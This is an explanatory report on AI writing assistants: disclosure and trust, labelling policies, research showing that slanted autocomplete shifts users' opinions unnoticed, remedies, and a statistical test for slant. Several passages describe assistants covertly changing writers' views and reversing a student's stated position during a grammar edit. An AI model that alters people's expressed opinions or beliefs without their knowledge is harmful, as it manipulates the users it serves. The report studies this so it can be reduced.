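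The effect of disclosure on how readers see the writer also depends on the kind of message. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of texts ranging from an encyclopedia entry to a letter encouraging a friend in hospital, then to rate them again after being told that AI had supposedly written or edited some percentage of the text. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, and they fell furthest for social and personal writing. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant. AI had written all the texts, and the wording stayed the same, so the participants were reacting to the disclosure.

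Patients writing to a clinic may care more about getting a good answer than about who wrote it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. On a five-point scale, respondents were 0.30 points more satisfied with AI-drafted replies than with human ones. They were less satisfied when told that the author was AI than when told it was human, but more than 75% were satisfied in every case. Patients still have a strong interest in knowing whether a clinician checked the reply, which a label saying only "written with AI" leaves out.

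### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

Recipients who don't know about the AI may also see the sender differently. The largest test of this is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating, then as bullet points and then as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph from one of these, which the writers could edit to reflect their opinion. They changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

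A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. They judged each text and its writer on 29 characteristics, and AI changed the average judgement on all of them. The odds of readers placing a writer in a higher education category were about five times greater with AI. Writers also seemed more confident, friendlier and less angry. The researchers asked the writers separately how acceptable they would find such changes, where 50 meant ambivalent:

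| How the writing or writer seemed | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale | Writers' average acceptance, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More politically extreme | Between +4 and +5 | 35.0 |

Writers generally welcomed changes to the quality of their writing but disliked changes to their apparent opinions, emotions or background.

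Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. People don't always describe themselves accurately, but the result makes it harder to argue that "distortion" is an unfair word and that AI mostly corrects mistaken impressions. AI could still correct them for someone who knows a subject well but writes about it badly.

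A second study tested whether writers accepted these changes because they were unaware of them. Another 669 writers did the same task, and most had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Different groups were warned of changes that writers tended to like, changes they tended to dislike, or both. None of the warnings reliably affected how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Among writers who saw no warning, 57.8% preferred the AI version.

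The researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference. That may go too far, because the warnings described what AI tends to do without pointing to anything in the writer's own paragraph. A person can accept that AI often exaggerates opinions and still miss where it exaggerated theirs. A more useful warning might be "You called the policy risky in your notes, but this draft calls it disastrous." The study didn't test a warning like this.

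Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. Another method, which generated several paragraphs and picked the one predicted to distort the writer's position least, removed about 55% of the extremity that AI had added. But it also made the writing seem less clear and confident. The share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, which gives vendors a commercial reason to leave the distortion in.

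The changed impressions can also affect what readers do. In a game with real money, 802 readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, and they gave an average of 1.56 pence more when AI had helped. Among another 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. In many of those cases the writer's own paragraph was probably weak, so better prose may explain part of the difference.

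The study covered political opinions from strangers in one country, whereas Tom knows Maria from earlier emails and phone calls. But it does show that a sender's approval of a draft does little to protect the recipient, since Maria can sincerely approve a sentence that makes her sound surer than she is.

### What disclosure costs the sender

AI can thus earn a sender extra trust as long as nobody mentions it, but disclosing it tends to reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments involving managers, professors, analysts, designers and others, in which people consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. The loss of trust appeared with different wordings and with both voluntary and compulsory disclosure. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell by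 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it.

The same two researchers found the penalty again in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026). Ninety-four people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who then learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less than those who saw no mention of AI. They also thought his behaviour was less typical and that he was less committed and authentic. A supplementary experiment produced the same pattern. Schilke and Reimann argue that the suspicion starts with unfamiliarity. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. But they measured these perceptions without varying them separately, so the order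 of causes remains uncertain.

An Australian study, *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026), had a more encouraging result for ordinary business email. In it, 547 people read a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, then learned that its sender, "JT", had written it alone, used AI to refine his thoughts, or left the writing entirely to AI. For the work email, trust in JT averaged 5.53 out of 7 when he wrote alone and 5.38 when AI helped, which was not a statistically significant difference. It fell to 4.11 when AI wrote everything. On social media, even partial help reduced trust, from 5.59 to 4.80.

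Maria may therefore lose little by telling Tom that AI tidied up an email she had thought through. Senders lose more when AI replaces their contribution or when the message is personal.

Participants in the Australian experiment also rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7 on average. They expected disclosure to barely affect their opinion of a text, although the experiment suggests otherwise. Customers could therefore underestimate how much they would mind AI-written emails if a company asked them.

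### Whether hiding AI costs more

Senders are often told that hiding AI use is riskier than admitting it, because recipients will suspect it or find out. Suspicion and discovery are separate risks, and the evidence for each is different.

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) compared disclosed AI use with suspected AI use. The researchers showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex": a thank-you message, one of two job applications, or feedback on a project. Participants rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower when they learned that AI had generated the entire email and he had changed nothing than when they learned that he had written it himself. When they learned only that he might have used AI, the gap was 0.43 standard deviations. When nobody mentioned AI, they rated him about as highly as when they knew he had written the email himself.

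Suspicion therefore hurt Alex much less than disclosure did. Zhu and Molnar calculated from the size of the gaps that participants reminded about AI acted as if there was roughly a one-in-five chance he had used it. Yet 46% of participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. The experiment took place in late 2024, and people may be more suspicious now.

Recipients can also suspect the wrong person. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue in a messaging app that randomly offered some of them suggested replies. Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used the suggestions. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). The more they suspected their partner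 of using suggestions, the less cooperative they found that person and the less close they felt to them, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. This doesn't establish that suspicion caused the bad impression, since participants may also have assumed that an unfriendly partner was using the suggestions.

Actual use improved the relationship. The researchers estimated that if all of a partner's messages had been suggested replies rather than none, ratings on the study's questionnaires would have risen by 15.7 points for cooperation and 21.8 for closeness. These estimates go far beyond what people did, since suggestions made up only about 14% of messages. Ratings probably improved because the suggestions tended to be cheerful. A sender who accepts "Sounds great, thank you!" without disclosing it may therefore seem warmer, while someone who writes every word is judged harshly if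 the messages sound automated.

Discovery is more costly. In *The transparency dilemma*, people lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. That supports the warning about getting caught, but a sender deciding whether to stay silent also has to consider how likely that is. Leaving aside ethics and the smaller cost of suspicion, hiding AI is cheaper for the sender when:

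*chance of exposure < cost of disclosing ÷ cost of exposure*

If being found out did twice as much harm to the sender as disclosing, for example, silence would be the better choice unless recipients found out more than half the time. Recipients seem poor at detecting AI unaided, so silence is probably the better choice for a single email. It is riskier for a salesperson who writes to the same customer for years, or whose firm keeps logs. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), which examines freelance work, cites earlier research showing that many workers conceal their AI use.

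The evidence suggests that recipients think less of senders who disclose AI help, especially when AI did most of the work. Being found out seems to hurt senders more than disclosing, though most of the evidence for this comes from one research team. The evidence doesn't show that suspicion alone hurts them more than disclosing does. A policy therefore can't rely on senders' self-interest to keep recipients informed.

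### Three labelling policies

Readers and writers also disagree about when a label is necessary. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) had 727 Americans imagine either reading or writing a text produced with AI, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story. For readers, the odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 3.5 times higher if the writer had let AI take the lead, and 2.6 times higher if the writer had used its text with few changes. The writer's effort made no clear difference. Writers were much less likely than readers to think disclosure necessary when AI had taken the lead, but in the statistical model this gap almost disappeared when the writer had closely directed the AI.

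A vendor or employer could label everything AI touched, label only substantial drafting and autonomous sending, or leave the decision to the sender.

| Policy | Corrected typo | Drafted condolence note | Automatic sales follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | Label | Label, however much the sender contributed | Label |
| Label substantial drafting and autonomous sending | No label | Label if AI supplied most of the text and the sender changed little | Label |
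| Leave it to the sender | Probably no label | Sender decides, with good reason to stay silent | Firm decides, with good reason to stay silent |

Labelling every email that had any AI help avoids having to judge how much help is too much. If every email carried a label, people might also stop holding it against individual senders. But the label wouldn't help recipients distinguish an email with one corrected typo from one that nobody had read before it went out. Until the stigma faded, it could also penalise people with dyslexia or those writing in a second language for using a spelling checker.

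One option is to let senders decide whether to disclose AI help, because they know things that software can't measure, such as how much thought went into a message. For example, Maria might be writing to Tom, a customer whose father has died. If she dictates three memories of his father and AI puts them into sentences, the message expresses her own feelings, even if AI chose most of the words. If she types "condolences, customer's father died" and sends the result, the message suggests thought that she didn't give it. Only Maria can reliably tell these cases apart, but she also has the most to lose by admitting to the second.

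**Labelling substantial drafting and autonomous sending** is the best of the three options, because it informs recipients when they are most likely to be misled. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act similarly exempts standard editing from its marking duty. Drafting should count as substantial when AI supplied most of the text, or its main facts, judgements or feelings, and the sender changed little. The sender's ability to write the message alone shouldn't count, even though Fang and colleagues found that it affected people's answers. Counting it would put the label most often on people who find writing difficult.

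The boundary will still be hard to draw for rewriting. When Röttger and colleagues gave AI a writer's full paragraph to improve, readers' impressions changed by an average of 6.0 points, compared with 10.2 when AI worked from bullet points. A rewrite can keep every argument and still turn "I'm inclined to agree" into "I strongly agree". Counting AI-written words would miss this, so the software should point out changes in certainty to senders before they send the message.

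For the condolence note, the mail program should suggest a disclosure and let Maria edit or remove it. An automatic stamp under a message of sympathy could hurt Tom, and the program can't detect whether Maria meant the words in the message. The suggestion might also prompt her to write two sentences of her own, which would be better for Tom than a label. If she kept the draft, she could mention the AI's help in her own words.

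The sales follow-up needs a compulsory label because no person wrote or checked that particular message. "Just thinking about our chat last week" would be false if nobody was thinking about it. The label could read "Our AI assistant sent this message automatically. Reply 'person' to reach Owen." The recipient then knows what happened and can decide how much time to spend on an answer.

Schilke and Reimann found in experiments that compulsory labels don't remove the trust penalty for disclosing AI use. They also warn that without strong enforcement, people who comply will be trusted less than those who don't. A firm can apply labels consistently to messages its own system sends, but not to text that employees paste in from a separate chatbot. For pasted text, it has to rely on a workplace disclosure rule, and managers shouldn't mark down employees who follow it.

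### When the sender did not know

All three policies assume that somebody knows AI was involved, but with a default-on feature, the person whose name is on the message may not know. Suppose an administrator turns on a CRM function that writes to customers who haven't replied for ten days. It sends one of them a reminder under Owen's name, and Owen learns of it when the customer answers.

Owen can't be responsible for disclosing AI's role in a message he never saw. His firm should decide whether the function may send messages, since it chose to use the function and benefits from the sales. If the firm allows automatic sending, it must label the messages, and it shouldn't use Owen's name without his agreement. The vendor should make the label part of automatic sending, so that an administrator who overlooks the setting doesn't accidentally deceive customers. Neither Owen nor the administrator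 should be able to remove the label from messages that no person has approved.

If Owen writes an email himself and a feature changes its tone as he presses "Send", a label for the customer wouldn't be enough, because the message might no longer say what Owen meant. The vendor should show him the new wording and wait for his approval. He can then restore his own text or accept the change, and the ordinary rule for substantial drafting applies.

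If Owen discovers the change only after sending the email, the vendor should give him both versions so he can decide whether a warmer greeting is worth mentioning. If the AI altered a price, a promise or a statement of fact, the firm should send the customer a correction that explains how the error happened.

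## Keeping suggestions from changing users' views unnoticed

If a mail program shows a user its new wording before they send an email, they can restore what they meant to say, but only if they still know what that was. An inline suggestion appears while the user is still deciding what to say, so it can change their opinion as well as their wording.

Suppose Priya's employer asks staff to comment on a plan to end working from home. She types "I think the plan" and pauses, and the words "would help new staff learn from their colleagues" appear in faint type. Priya hadn't thought about new staff, but now she thinks about them instead of whatever would have occurred to her next. She can accept the words with one key, but to replace them she has to find another argument and phrase it. If a colleague later asks her opinion, she may remember making that point and conclude that she rather likes the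 plan.

### Experiments with slanted assistants

In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

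The researchers asked participants about their earlier opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant could already have affected the answer. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues addressed this problem in a later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The study's two experiments had a total of 2,582 participants. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

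*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group could press the tab key to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

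The survey used a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who received the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. An average of half a point could mean half the group moved one step, or fewer people moved further. The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

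About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose whether to accept anything. However, Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who accepted nothing in the later experiment probably started further from the AI's position. That would make the shift harder to detect.

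In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. If a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the assistant might suggest adding that it should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the suggested position, while those without it did not.

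Few people noticed the assistant's influence. Roughly three-quarters of those who had it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a majority completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking.

The researchers also warned some participants in the second experiment about the bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the result was a surprise, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

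Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may infer what they believe from what they have written, they may adjust their beliefs to avoid contradicting it, or the arguments they have just written about may come to mind more easily when the survey asks for an opinion. The experiments were not designed to decide between these explanations. The answer matters for design because a remedy that stops people from accepting slanted text might not help if reading it is enough to change their views.

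### What happens when a suggestion appears

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined the process moment by moment. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each person's session to them and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment.

In the interviews, people said they started with their own memories and ideas. The assistant's suggestions then filled the pause in which they would have thought of the next point. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", one participant said. Writers began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about social media.

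Suggestions often passed that test easily. Some people accepted a sentence because it didn't contradict anything they planned to say, and others because they admired the prose. One participant had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Two said they eventually trusted the assistant enough to press tab before reading the whole suggestion.

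Writers then personalized the suggested text by shortening it, changing "however" to "but" or adding an example from their own lives. They usually kept the underlying point. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about. Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing. Participants felt in control because they could refuse or edit anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

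The logs support this account. People with an assistant took an average of 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, apparently because they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or access to news, the odds that their essay covered the topic were about four times higher. The odds were still 1.65 times higher when the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves. This could explain how people who accept no suggestions can still shift towards the AI's position.

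Some of that association could arise because the writer's text shapes the suggestions. Someone who starts writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But the 2023 experiment assigned the favourable and critical assistants at random, and the two groups wrote about noticeably different topics, which their existing interests can't easily explain.

### How far the results apply to ordinary software

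The assistants in these experiments were much more slanted than a vendor's ordinary product is likely to be. Independent raters judged that 86% of the 2023 assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. The researchers chose a strong slant to find out whether influence was possible. A milder slant might have a smaller effect or none, and the results don't show how the effect changes with the strength of the slant.

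The experiments also used social and political topics, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose one on which views weren't too entrenched. Most office email is about things like delivery dates and meeting rooms, where there is little opinion to shift. But some workplace writing involves judgement. A manager who accepts the suggestion "could show more initiative" in a staff appraisal might come to believe it, though none of these experiments tested that.

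Participants were paid volunteers with little at stake and some reason to finish quickly. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant affected the posts of people who wrote for less than 160 seconds about twice as much as the posts of people who took four to six minutes. The slower writers' posts still shifted, so haste doesn't fully explain the effect. People answering email at work may hurry too, but they also face the consequences of what they send.

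Nobody knows how long the change lasts. Both teams measured opinions soon after the writing, and a shift of half a point could disappear by the following week. It could also grow in someone who uses the same assistant every day for a year, unless that person learned to ignore its suggestions.

These limits make the size of the effect in ordinary use very uncertain. They give less reason to doubt that an assistant can influence people without their noticing, since the 2026 study also found this, and it used newer models, covered several topics and measured people's opinions beforehand.

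### Slant that nobody intended

An assistant can change the text even if its vendor never instructed it to take sides. Röttger and colleagues found that ordinary models added political extremity, and all three models they tested changed readers' impressions in much the same way. No two models had clear effects in opposite directions on any measure, so a vendor probably can't solve the problem by switching to another company's model.

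In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot they could use however they liked. The share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher among the 27 who used it heavily than among people who wrote without AI. Heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were. The chatbot may not explain all of the difference in neutrality, because participants chose how much to use it and those with no firm opinion may have been more likely to rely on it.

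The same researchers also gave three models 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each. When the students revised their own essays, they made small changes in varied directions. The models made larger changes that mostly shifted the essays towards support for self-driving cars, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After a grammar edit, the sentence said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason for opposing the technology.

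AI made opinions look more extreme in one study and produced more neutral essays in the other, perhaps because the tasks differed. Röttger and colleagues gave the models a position to argue, while people writing about money could ask the chatbot for an essay without stating a position. A vendor therefore can't assume that its assistant pushes in the same direction for every task.

Neither study measured whether the writers' own opinions had changed afterwards. There is good evidence that ordinary assistants alter the positions people express, and that deliberately slanted ones alter what people believe. It is plausible that ordinary assistants also change their users' beliefs, but these studies do not establish it.

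### Writing that becomes more alike

Ordinary assistants also make different people's writing more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a large human-computer interaction conference, reviews earlier research on this effect. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less varied when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI kept the core content while making the writing more uniform and less complex.

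The last result shows that style can converge without opinions converging, and some writers want that. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that rewriting research abstracts with a model weakened traces of the authors' native languages. A researcher who worries that reviewers will mark down unusual English may welcome this. The study calls its result an upper bound because one model rewrote every abstract, while real authors use AI more selectively.

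More is lost when the suggestions replace what a writer knows. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions led Indian participants to describe their own culture in more uniform and more Western terms. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI, compared with 18% for Americans. A suggestion that describes Diwali as a time for "enjoying traditional foods and spending time with family" is accurate but could describe almost any festival.

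### Why an indicator doesn't protect people

Participants in these experiments could see which words came from the assistant. In the 2023 experiment, the suggestions were grey, and instructions for using the assistant appeared above the text. This was good notice by the standards of most AI indicators. Participants could tell that AI was making suggestions, but they were not told that the suggestions favored one side, and most didn't realize it.

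A more informative label might not help, since telling people about the bias did not change how much their views shifted. Writers also did not edit more when Röttger and colleagues warned them. The slant comes partly from arguments missing from the suggestions, which an icon beside a sentence cannot point out.

Gao and colleagues had more success with another kind of notice. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to complete two short writing tasks with inline suggestions. Before writing, some saw a bar chart of values attributed to the AI, such as the importance it gave to family, work and religion. The AI's share of the final text was 24% for people who saw the chart at the start and 36% for those who saw no chart. Essays by people who saw the chart at the start were also less alike. The AI's share did not clearly fall when people saw the chart after answering questions about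 their own values, or when the chart compared their values with the AI's.

This result is encouraging but doesn't contradict the evidence that warnings failed. The researchers measured how much AI text people used, not what they believed, and people's beliefs can shift even if they use none of it. Most of the suggestions were also neutral towards the values in the chart. The intervention may have worked by making people more deliberate rather than by helping them spot a particular bias.

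An indicator is still necessary, but a vendor shouldn't treat it as permission to leave a slant in place. Anthropic's rule against influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing has a similar gap for autocomplete, because nobody can disclose a slant they haven't looked for.

### Five ways to reduce the influence

**Suggestions can appear only on request**, when the writer presses a button. This prevents the interruption that Bhat and colleagues describe, and people who never press the button see no suggestions. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends this design after an evaluation in which writers still felt some ownership of the text, though less than when they wrote unaided. However, people may forget that help is available, and some, such as those who find typing difficult, may need automatic suggestions. A requested suggestion can also be just as slanted as an automatic one.

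**AI features could hold back suggestions until the user has written something.** In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people came up with supporting ideas for an essay, either with AI from the start or alone first and then with AI. Those who began alone had ideas that overlapped less with the AI's and felt more ownership of the result (an average rating of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0). It is a reasonable guess that the delay also protects users from persuasion, but the researchers didn't measure opinions on the essay topic. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

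The delay before a suggestion appears has to depend on what the writer has written rather than how long they have paused. The 2023 assistant appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and even a five-second delay would probably interrupt someone who was thinking. A text editor could wait until the writer has stated a position or listed a few points.

An assistant could show **several alternatives** at once. If Priya saw one argument for ending home working and one against, neither would look like the obvious way to continue. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) explains that a single assistant may pull many writers towards similar ideas, while several with different roles could expose them to a wider range. It also warns that extra assistants can distract people. Its writing experiment measures quality, confidence and the variety of ideas, but not changes in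 opinion. Alternatives from one slanted model may all lean the same way. Participants in the 2023 experiment could request a new suggestion at any time, and the assistant still influenced them.

**Withholding suggestions on contested opinions** has the most direct support, because people who wrote without an assistant in the second 2026 experiment didn't shift their views. But it is hard to decide what counts as contested. A list containing abortion and the death penalty would miss a staff appraisal or a dispute between neighbours, and the vendor's choice of topics could be political. A simpler rule is to stop suggesting text after phrases such as "I think" or "we should", while still correcting spelling. This would miss many opinions and block some harmless sentences, but users could understand it.

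Before releasing a writing assistant, a vendor can compare what people write with and without it, and fix or withdraw suggestions that push them in one direction. The test protects users only if the vendor acts on the results, and fixing the problem may make the product less popular, as Röttger and colleagues found when they reduced the extremity that AI had added.

None of the experiments described here tested whether any of the first three remedies prevents changes of opinion. For now, the best choice is to combine them according to the task. Inline suggestions can stay for routine phrases such as "please find attached", since they finish a thought the writer already has. Bhat and colleagues similarly propose showing suggestions inline when the writer's direction is clear and using a sidebar for suggestions that could change that direction, though they haven't tested this either. When people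 are forming or expressing an opinion, the software should offer suggestions only after they have written a first version and asked for help.

### A test for slant

Suppose a vendor wants to know whether its assistant favours one side on working from home. It recruits 800 people to answer the question "Should companies require staff to work in the office?" and randomly assigns half of them to write with the assistant. Everyone gets the same editor and the same amount of time.

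Raters who don't know which texts involved AI then score each sentence as 1 if it supports the requirement, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if it does both or neither. Jakesch and colleagues scored posts in this way, and where several raters judged the same sentence they agreed 84% of the time. A text's score is the average of its sentences, and the slant is the difference between the two groups:

*slant = average score with the assistant − average score without it*

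If the averages are 0.16 and 0.06, the slant is 0.10 in favour of office work. The deliberately biased assistants of 2023 produced a difference of about 0.29.

Even two groups who both wrote alone would differ slightly by chance, so the vendor also needs the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary if it repeated the test with new people:

*standard error = √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)*

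Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores in each group, and *n* is the number of texts. If both standard deviations are 0.58, the figure from the 2023 experiment, the standard error is √(0.58² ÷ 400 + 0.58² ÷ 400), or 0.041. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.08, so the 95% range for the slant is 0.02 to 0.18. This range doesn't include zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

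The vendor has to count texts rather than sentences in the calculation, because one person's sentences tend to express similar views, and treating them as independent opinions would make the result look more precise than it is. The vendor should also include everyone who had the assistant, even those who accepted no suggestions, because the suggestions can affect them too.

A vendor could easily design this test to find nothing. With the same slant of 0.10, the result depends heavily on the number of writers:

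| Writers in each group | Margin of error | 95% range for the slant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.23 | −0.13 to 0.33 |
| 400 | ±0.08 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 1,600 | ±0.04 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

With 50 writers in each group, the vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant slant", although the range includes a slant as large as the one in the 2023 experiment. The vendor should decide in advance how much slant it will tolerate, and pass the assistant only if the whole range falls within that limit. With a limit of 0.10 in either direction, none of the three results in the table passes. A measured slant of 0.03 with 1,600 writers in each group would pass, because its range is −0.01 to 0.07. The limit is a judgement, since no experiment has established a slant too small to affect anyone's opinion.

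Vendors should measure slant separately for each topic, because an assistant that leans left on housing and right on crime could average close to zero across both. But a vendor that tests 20 topics should expect about one false alarm even if the assistant has no slant, so it should retest any worrying result with new writers before acting on it.

The average can also hide a move towards the middle, like the one in the essays about money. Suppose that without the assistant, 40% of texts support office work, 40% oppose it and 20% are neutral. With the assistant, the shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. The slant is zero, yet many people have stopped expressing a view, so the vendor should also compare the share of neutral texts.

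Text scores don't show whether anybody's beliefs changed. To find out, the vendor can ask participants for their opinion a few weeks before they write, immediately afterwards and again a month later, with unrelated questions mixed in. The last survey would also help show how long the influence lasts, which is still unknown.

Recruiting thousands of writers is expensive, particularly for a small company. A cheaper first check is to give the model several hundred unfinished texts, half arguing for each side, and have raters score its suggestions. This would catch a strong slant before anyone uses the feature, but it wouldn't show how people respond to it. Vendors should repeat at least this check whenever they change the model or its instructions, because an update could introduce a slant without changing anything users can see.

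## Measuring whether users noticed and wanted the feature

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results, have more than 2.5 billion "monthly active users". People get these answers without asking for them, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that users can't turn them off, though they can filter the results down to web links after each search. When Google gave a figure of 1.5 billion in 2025, Search Engine Land's *Google hypes AI Overviews, refuses to answer CTR question* (2025) objected that AI Overviews are "a default search feature, not a product". Google probably counts anyone whose search produced an AI Overview as an "active user".

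Usage figures for AI in email and documents are often better than this, but they still come from telemetry, which records what people did, not what they knew or wanted.

### What the software records

| Event | What it establishes | Why it doesn't show awareness or consent |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The software put a summary on the screen | The user may have scrolled past it |
| Click | The user pressed something | It may have been a slip, or an attempt to close the card |
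| Acceptance | Suggested text entered the document | The user may have deleted it a moment later |
| Dismissal | The user closed one card | The card may have been in the way, and the user may want others |
| Settings change | The user found a switch and used it | The user may have wanted something else that the switch controls |

Even a deliberate click on a summary isn't consent to the processing that produced it, because the software had already read the thread.

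Microsoft's workplace reports count people as active Copilot users only if they perform an "intentional action", such as submitting a prompt. Opening the Copilot pane isn't enough. In Outlook, users have to press a button to get a thread summary, so a count of those summaries at least reflects a decision. The rule is looser for meetings. Viewing the AI notes from a recorded Teams meeting counts, and since December 2025 so does viewing a document that Microsoft's AI meeting assistant generated in Loop, its shared workspace. Someone might open that document to find out what people decided in the meeting, without knowing or caring that AI wrote it.

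Google's *Review Gemini usage in your organization* also limits its reports to "active usage", which excludes suggestions that people ignore. Active usage includes using AI to summarise email, but it's unclear from the definition whether a Gmail summary card that opens by itself counts. The underlying logs also cover proactive summaries and suggested replies. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* lists an "inactive" category for events not counted as active use.

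Administrators can struggle to interpret these logs. In *Which action fields should be excluded when measuring human actions*, a 2026 thread on a Google forum, one administrator asks how to separate human actions from background processing. Another customer recommends relying on Google's categories, but adds that two events on the administrator's "active" list seem to come from prompts that appear automatically when someone opens Gemini. The definitions can also change. In January 2026, Google (2026) warned administrators that their figures for Meet might shift because it had made the count more accurate.

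A low opt-out rate is just as ambiguous. Meta's *AI-Assisted SQL Authoring at Industry Scale* (2024), about a tool that helps employees write database queries, lists an opt-out rate of about 0.3% among its adoption results. Meta's staff probably know how to change a setting in their own tools, so the figure is some evidence that they didn't mind the feature. The same rate in Gmail would be weaker evidence, because many users might never have found the setting.

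### How acceptance became the target

Clicks and saved typing became the usual measures of success with Google's early writing aids. Smart Reply, which offered three short answers to an email, helped write about 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app. The engineers also used clicks to compare designs, and *Smart Reply* (2016) reports that the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% when they stopped making the three answers different from one another. But users never saw about 22% of the distinct suggestions the system generated each day, sometimes because they didn't open the email or scroll to the end.

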